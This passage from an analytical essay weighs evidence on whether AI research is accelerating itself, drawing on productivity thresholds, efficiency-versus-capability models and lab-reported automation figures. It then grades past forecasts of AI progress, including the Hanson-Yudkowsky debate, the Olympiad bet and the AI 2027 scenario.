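To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They calculate that progress can sustain its own acceleration only if a one-point gain raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

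The threshold rests on two estimates. The first is that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs, such as staff and chips, have each been tripling every year. This implies that each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort needed to sustain the same percentage growth. The second is that, across many models, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more index points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points. To meet the threshold, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, an increase of 15% to 17% per point, depending on whether one compounds the gains.

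They estimate the actual gain at 9% a point, based on the Anthropic survey in which staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Spreading the fourfold gain evenly over those 16 points turns a comparison with people working without AI into an estimate of what each small improvement adds. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research at least nine times as productive.

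Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only human work, which is one of several inputs to research. If the true gain was twofold, each point added about 4%.

But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the first eight points together made researchers only 1.2 times as productive, and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain, then each of the last eight raised productivity by an average of 16%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. They point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

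The threshold is uncertain too. In one estimate, algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated actual gain of 9%. But if research inputs are now growing faster than threefold, as OpenAI's rapidly increasing use of AI for coding suggests, the threshold would be higher. Comparing the gain with the threshold therefore gives only weak evidence that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

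The speedups on Anthropic's training-code task can't give a better estimate, because every model starts from the same code. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial that measures how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity.

### Cheaper copies and more capable systems

A new AI system can improve on its predecessor by doing the same work with less computing power, which lets a laboratory run more copies, or by doing work its predecessor could not. Models that describe AI progress with a single number treat the two kinds of improvement as interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that such models imply enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

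Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency, which lets the same computers do the work of more researchers, from capability, which lets AI do more kinds of tasks. Suppose a laboratory's computers can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, and its AI can do 50 of 100 research tasks. A tenfold gain in efficiency raises the AI workforce to 10,000, but the other 50 tasks still have to wait for people. A more capable model that can do 80 tasks lets people concentrate on the remaining 20, but the original AI workforce of 1,000 now has to cover 80 tasks instead of 50. In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

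In the apple-picking analogy, greater efficiency adds more robots of the same height, so the same branches are cleared sooner. Cunningham and Shetty assumed that AI labour was already abundant, so their model shows only the limit set by capability.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a rule for how much research speeds up when machines get better at tasks they already do. In the short run, the elasticity of research progress with respect to machines' performance equals their share of research spending. If machines account for 30% of a laboratory's budget, making them 10% better speeds up research by about 3%. As they improve further, their share of spending falls and so does the benefit of the next improvement, unless they also take over new tasks. Jones calls machines' performance on their existing tasks "machine intelligence",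 although it is closer to what Tadepalli means by efficiency. To apply the rule, outsiders would need to know how AI companies divide their research budgets, but the companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on running AI for their own research.

Tadepalli estimates whether efficiency and capability have each been improving fast enough. He calculates a return for each, which must be above 1 for an acceleration to sustain itself:

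| | What has to improve | Estimated return | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Research output from a given amount of computing power, on tasks AI already does | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | The share of research tasks AI can do | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The efficiency figure means that each doubling of research input has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed. The capability figure relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length, and takes the mix of task lengths from METR's test. On that basis, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. He counts only the growth in time horizons that he credits to better software, a little under half, because training runs would stop growing if computing power were fixed.

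Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence, which is poor. A more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Researchers also disagree more about efficiency than about any other input. One of his sources implies that AI becomes more than three times as efficient each year, and another implies a gain of only about 9%.

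Ord also separates efficiency from intelligence, and he treats models based on efficiency alone as a lower bound, because AI could improve its own intelligence too. Tadepalli finds that efficiency alone isn't enough, but he starts with AI that can do only some of the work. The models Ord has in mind start with AI that can already do research as well as people, so no human tasks remain to slow it down. Tadepalli's result is therefore more relevant to today's laboratories, and Ord's to what might happen after full automation.

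Ord also warns that even an accurate elasticity describes only the period when it was measured. A value above one is some evidence for an explosion, but later returns could be lower. He adds that behaviour near the borderline depends on differences far too small to measure, and Tadepalli's 1.07 is very near that borderline.

Tadepalli leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could slow progress. He also leaves out AI with much better research judgement than any person. In his model, such an AI would only be more efficient at choosing experiments, but its choices might lead to discoveries that any number of weaker systems would miss.

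### What the laboratories report

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. All of the following figures come from the companies themselves:

| Measure | Company | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | Anthropic | From a few per cent to over 80% | January 2025 to May 2026 |
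| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many | 2024 to spring 2026 |
| Share of research and development work AI completes with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | From 1% to 26% | March to August 2026 |
| How often AI beats human researchers at research decisions | Anthropic | From 50% to 64% | Models of 2025 to Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Share of research compute used to run AI for coding | OpenAI | 100 times as large | Six months to July 2026 |

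The two measures of code are the weakest evidence of the pace of research, because finished output rises much less than coding speed, as Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at the company now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. A Redwood Research post also argued that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

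Anthropic's 26% figure is more informative because it covers research as well as programming. The company divided its work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated each one. Outsiders can't check the ratings because Anthropic published only the totals.

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and at no cost, but didn't help with the rest, people could spend all their time on the remaining 74%, and research would go at least 1.35 times as fast. In Tadepalli's model, it would go up to about 2.2 times as fast if plentiful results from the automated tasks could partly make up for scarcer human work. AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the real limit is higher.

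The 26% can also be used to check Tadepalli's estimate for capability. The share of work that AI did not complete on its own fell by a quarter, from 99% to 74%, in about five months. At the rate Tadepalli estimates from time horizons, it would have fallen by about 65%. If the slower rate were correct, his return on capability would be about 1 instead of 3.45, and capability would limit progress about as much as efficiency does. However, Anthropic may be slow to hand over work that Claude could already do, so its figures could understate capability.

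The comparison of research decisions comes closest to measuring judgement, but it covers single choices, not whole projects. Evidence on open-ended research is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that the length of real tasks its systems complete has grown slowly, which is consistent with those failures.

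It is also unclear how much faster progress becomes when researchers are more productive. After the survey that reported a fourfold productivity gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. It treats the absence of a near-doubling as a reason to doubt the survey. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likewise concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

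Lifland and colleagues later inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's assessment. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate, under which such a speedup would require a far larger productivity gain than Anthropic's staff had reported. The speedup fits Redwood's guess much better.

A speedup of 1.7 times does not show that AI progress sustains its own acceleration. Anthropic could also have added staff and computing power during the year, whereas the condition requires progress to keep accelerating without them. The evidence would be much stronger if a developer stopped adding chips and each new model still raised the pace of research. If the pace stayed at 1.7 times the old one, AI would have given research a large, lasting speedup but no further acceleration, and ten more generations would take as long as the present rate suggests.

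## Which comparison has forecast better so far

People have used both comparisons to forecast AI since at least 2008, and some of their predictions can now be checked. But few of these predictions depended on which comparison the forecaster used, so a correct prediction is often weak evidence for the comparison.

### Where past cases help

Reference-class forecasting has done best when there were many past cases and they were much alike. Members of Kahneman's curriculum team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

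Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, found that rail lines cost about 45% more on average than their planners had estimated. In 2004 he and his colleagues calculated that British planners should add 40% to a rail estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The correction works as long as new railways overrun about as much as old ones did. Flyvbjerg had dozens of railways to learn from, while Hanson has three accelerations of economic growth, none of which involved a machine that could do research.

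The history of technology is a larger comparison class. Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate and found ten large ones. Some came from thresholds, as Yudkowsky would expect. The first aeroplane that could cross the Atlantic non-stop was much faster than any ship, so the record crossing time fell abruptly even though aeroplanes had been improving for years. Other jumps had little practical effect. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells six times as high as anything people had launched before, but it achieved little militarily in the First World War.

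The researchers deliberately searched for trends that might contain jumps, so their count doesn't show how common jumps are. One reader tried to correct for this and estimated that about 24% of technologies had one. The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought the figure for AI might be as low as 5%. He argued that people had already worked on AI for 60 years, and that nothing in the field resembled the new physics that made nuclear weapons possible. He added that predicting a jump near human-level AI is more specific than predicting a jump at some point. His estimate is lower because he adjusted for what he thought was special about AI, and past cases can't show whether those adjustments were right.

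### Grading the 2008 debate

In 2023 a reviewer graded the predictions that Hanson and Yudkowsky had made in their debate and in related writings up to 2013. The reviewer took the predictions from a single collection of about 700 pages, to avoid selecting either man's best or worst, and kept only the questions on which strong evidence had since appeared. For each question, the reviewer asked whether what happened would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

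| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a database of facts that people entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Would programmed AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably not, by a small margin | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Could different AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes, once their designs converged | No | Hanson |
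| Would an improvement to one system carry over to others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Would better algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though other ways of weighting the questions would give anything from a tie to a clear win for him. Yudkowsky's largest miss was about computing power. He had roughly estimated that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. But from 2012 to 2020, developers doubled the computing power of AI training runs about every six months, and most of the progress in AI depended on that growth.

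The reviewer left other questions open, including how much AI needs to draw on human knowledge. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI could do without most of what humanity had learned, and in 2017 AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying any human games. Hanson thought accumulated knowledge would be essential, and developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written.

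Readers disputed several of the verdicts. Some said companies usually train new models from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. They also said that combining two models by averaging their parameters works mainly when the models shared their early training. Another argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's algorithms than from today's chips. A reader also complained that the reviewer had been too kind to Hanson, whose enthusiasm for Cyc suggests he would not have expected today's general-purpose systems to work.

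The rows on sharing are the most relevant to the choice of comparison. If improvements spread easily, the leading AI will meet rivals almost as good, and a forecaster should compare it with them. The dependence on computing power is also relevant, because a small project can't easily leap ahead in secret if it needs a huge data centre. But the verdicts on Cyc and brain copies are about how people would build AI, not what the world would be like when it arrived. Both men also expected growth to become explosive eventually, so we can't tell from the grading how fast a takeoff would be.

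### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that events would settle before superintelligence arrived. The clearest one they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their final positions. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of a gold. Christiano had started with lower odds of a gold and raised them after studying past contest papers, because some problems suit machines and four correct solutions are sometimes enough.

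AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the four-and-a-half-hour limit. The Olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42. Simon Willison, in a blog post of the same title, noted that OpenAI's model had the same score and that both failed only on problem 6. Yudkowsky was therefore closer on the gold medal, though the problem both models missed is meant to be the hardest.

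Yudkowsky gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the win should double a neutral observer's odds favouring Yudkowsky's judgement over Christiano's. If no AI had won, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (his 92% divided by Yudkowsky's 84%).

Christiano had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on smooth growth in scale. But he added that it would show little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proof and there was hardly any trend to extend.

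Christiano's general picture matches how the gold came about better than his forecast did. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for silver. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages for them, and the systems needed two to three days of computing. A slightly worse system did come first, and anyone who started from it in 2024 would have been much less surprised by the next year's gold. Yudkowsky could reply that moving from specialised programs to a model that reads and writes ordinary language was more than a small step.

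A single question can't settle a disagreement this broad. Christiano had suggested collecting several events that he gave a 5% chance and Yudkowsky gave 20%. If five such events all failed to happen, the odds would shift in Christiano's favour by a factor of about 2.4. The two struggled to find such events because both mostly expected existing trends to continue in the near term.

### Forecasts of the pace of AI

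The scenario AI 2027 offered many more predictions to check. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75%, which is close to their own updated estimate.

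The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

A forecaster can be too optimistic about scores or revenue under either comparison, so the 65% mainly measures optimism. Two of the other results are more relevant. The scenario gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real gap between the top American companies was at most two months. That fits the expectation that a new system will have rivals nearly as good.

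The speedup of AI research is also relevant to the comparison, because it measures how much weaker systems contribute before stronger ones arrive. As of early 2026, this was one of the scenario's least accurate predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the speedup for early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was only about what they had originally assumed for the start. A critic calculated from their figures that AI was providing 17% of the predicted speedup.

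By November, METR's assessment of Anthropic had put the same measure ahead of the scenario, with progress possibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, weaker AI has already sped up progress in at least one laboratory, as the predecessor comparison requires.

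That verdict depends heavily on a single, partly redacted report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic producing it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said the debate urgently needed far more concrete evidence. Naam interprets OpenAI's data as showing that the scenario's task lengths still grow too fast.

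A survey of 421 people shows how forecasters without a detailed scenario did. Most came to it through X or the newsletter of the AI Digest, which ran it. About half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
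|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon raised to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, soon raised to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

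The forecasters predicted most benchmark scores fairly well but underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a forecaster's view of where AI is heading was a poor guide to how well they would forecast the next year.

The revenue result mildly favours Christiano, because weaker AI has been worth more than even enthusiasts had expected. But $30 billion is only about 0.03% of world output, and Yudkowsky had allowed for AI businesses larger than that. The result on public concern favours Yudkowsky. Christiano expected people to be alarmed well before the most powerful systems arrived, but in 2025 hardly any Americans ranked technology as the country's main problem.

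Experts in general have been less optimistic than these forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). The panel's definition of human-level AI requires it to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

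This counts against people who expect AI to improve slowly, but it doesn't show which comparison they should have used. An expert who treats each model as a small improvement on the last will still forecast too little progress if they expect too few models or underestimate how much each one adds. Someone who pictures superintelligence in a world without AI could also predict that it will arrive later than it does.

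### Extending trends and reasoning from first principles

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that the right method depends on the task. If AI can already do a task with some competence, extending past progress usually gives the better forecast. If AI can't do it at all, there is no useful trend to extend, and a forecaster should reason from first principles about how hard the task is, by asking how much computing power the human brain uses, how much training data exists and how easily a developer can tell good attempts from bad ones.

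His evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would resemble current AI. In 2012 Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. In an influential 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules, at a time when systems that learn their own rules were becoming dominant. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions.

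Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, that 23% of those would be worth automating, and that automation would cut their cost by about 15%. Multiplying the three gives 0.7%. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models. But he expects AI to learn many tasks over ten years that it can't do at all today, and he thinks most of the economic gains will come from those.

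To show the alternative, he estimates when developers might find learning algorithms as good as the brain's. Evolution found them using at most 10⁴⁵ computing operations, a limit he takes from thermodynamics. If developers have used up to 10³⁰ so far, 15 powers of ten remain. He assumes that success is equally likely at each power of ten, and that total computing will grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15. That gives a 20% chance of success by then, which he halves to 10% to allow for errors in the model. The result depends mostly on the assumption that success is equally likely at each power of ten, which nothing in the data supports.

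Erdil's rule fits some of the record. Forecasters did well on FrontierMath and reasonably well on programming, where they had recent scores to extend. Christiano was surprised by the Olympiad, where he had almost no recent scores to go on. But forecasters missed by 20 points on Cybench, even though AI could already solve a third of its tasks.

Forecasts from first principles have also failed badly. Yudkowsky, reasoning about the brain and the efficiency of algorithms, concluded that a desktop computer from 1996 would be enough to run a human-level mind. Erdil lists mainly failures of extrapolation, so we can't tell from his essay which method is more accurate overall.

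Forecasters using the predecessor comparison can extend a trend from earlier models. The unprepared-world comparison requires reasoning from first principles, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. Neither method implies a particular speed. For example, Erdil recommends reasoning from first principles about new abilities, but according to Epoch AI he has publicly argued that human-level AI is decades away.

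### Why waiting counts mainly against a fast takeoff

In 2023 Christiano argued that years without explosive growth are evidence against a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, AI should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, whereas in a fast one the explosion could come when AI's yearly revenue is anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion. Each time revenue passes another level in that range without an explosion, some of the possible fast takeoffs are ruled out.

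Suppose a fast takeoff is equally likely to begin at each power of ten in that range. If revenue reaches $1 billion without one, it has passed two of the six powers, which rules out a third of the possible fast takeoffs and raises the odds of a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. The factor is about 2.4 at $30.4 billion, the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and 3 at $100 billion.

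Waiting for a bus works the same way. Alice says it will come at noon, and Bob says it could come at any time between eleven and noon. Every minute without a bus makes Alice a little more likely to be right, and by a quarter to twelve the odds have moved in her favour by a factor of four. If the bus then arrives, she is wrong. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff is in Bob's position, except that the takeoff that would prove them right might leave nobody to collect on a bet. Christiano accepted that this was unfair to them but thought it unavoidable.

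One critic objected that Christiano had invented the prediction. The critic believed that today's language models were not early versions of the AI that would matter, so their revenue had nothing to do with a fast takeoff. The critic also thought it had been obvious for years that AI could earn at least $1 billion, since translation alone was a $60 billion industry.

Christiano replied that anyone who forecasts a fast takeoff must also believe that weaker systems won't transform the world first, whatever they call those systems. That is right, but it doesn't determine how strong the evidence is. A forecaster who always expected weaker AI to reach $1 trillion a year and then stall has not been contradicted so far. Christiano would ask why AI could earn $1 trillion but not $10 trillion, and the critic's answer was that language models would assist skilled people without replacing them. How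 much forecasters should update therefore depends on the probabilities they gave to different outcomes, which few people stated in advance.

The argument also works only while AI's effects keep growing. Someone who expects superintelligence within a year or two can say that weaker AI never had time to transform the economy, and low revenue would then be no evidence against their forecast.

### Observations that would separate the two

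Forecasters could test the two comparisons by using each to predict the gain from the same release. Before a laboratory adopts a new model, one group could base its prediction on the model's performance on work that only humans have optimised. Another group could base its prediction on how much the last few models added where people were already using their predecessors. In the apple-picking example, the first method gives an estimate of 13 months of human work for the successor, and the second gives four. A few releases would show which group's predictions were closer, and the groups could repeat the test in firms that had hardly used AI.

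Other observations would also help:

| What to observe | Evidence for the predecessor comparison | Evidence for the unprepared-world comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from a new model | Heavy users of the last model gain much less than firms that ignored it | Both gain about as much |
| New abilities in each release | AI takes on a few more kinds of work each time | AI takes on many kinds at once after adding little to any of them |
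| The leading laboratory's best internal model | Rivals have nearly the same abilities within months | Rivals lack whole abilities, and the gap grows |
| World output | Growth rises well above 3% while people still do much of the research | Growth stays near 3% until AI can do all of it |

Outsiders who saw only released models could misread the middle two rows. Mowshowitz says that public models alone could suggest a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace, but that this account doesn't hold once Anthropic's internal models are included. METR's researchers needed access to the company to see the difference. Comparing the leaders with their rivals would require similar access to several laboratories at once.

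The last row may have a result soon. In 2022 Christiano offered to bet that world output would double over four years before the end. Under the terms he sketched, Yudkowsky would win if growth went from below 10% in one year to 50% in the next, or once it was clear that AI research would reach its climax before the economy had time to grow quickly. In November 2026 Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also expects very rapid progress very soon. If Christiano is right, he will probably lose the bet on growth, but the cause would be the process he described in 2018, in which each AI system helps people build a somewhat better one.
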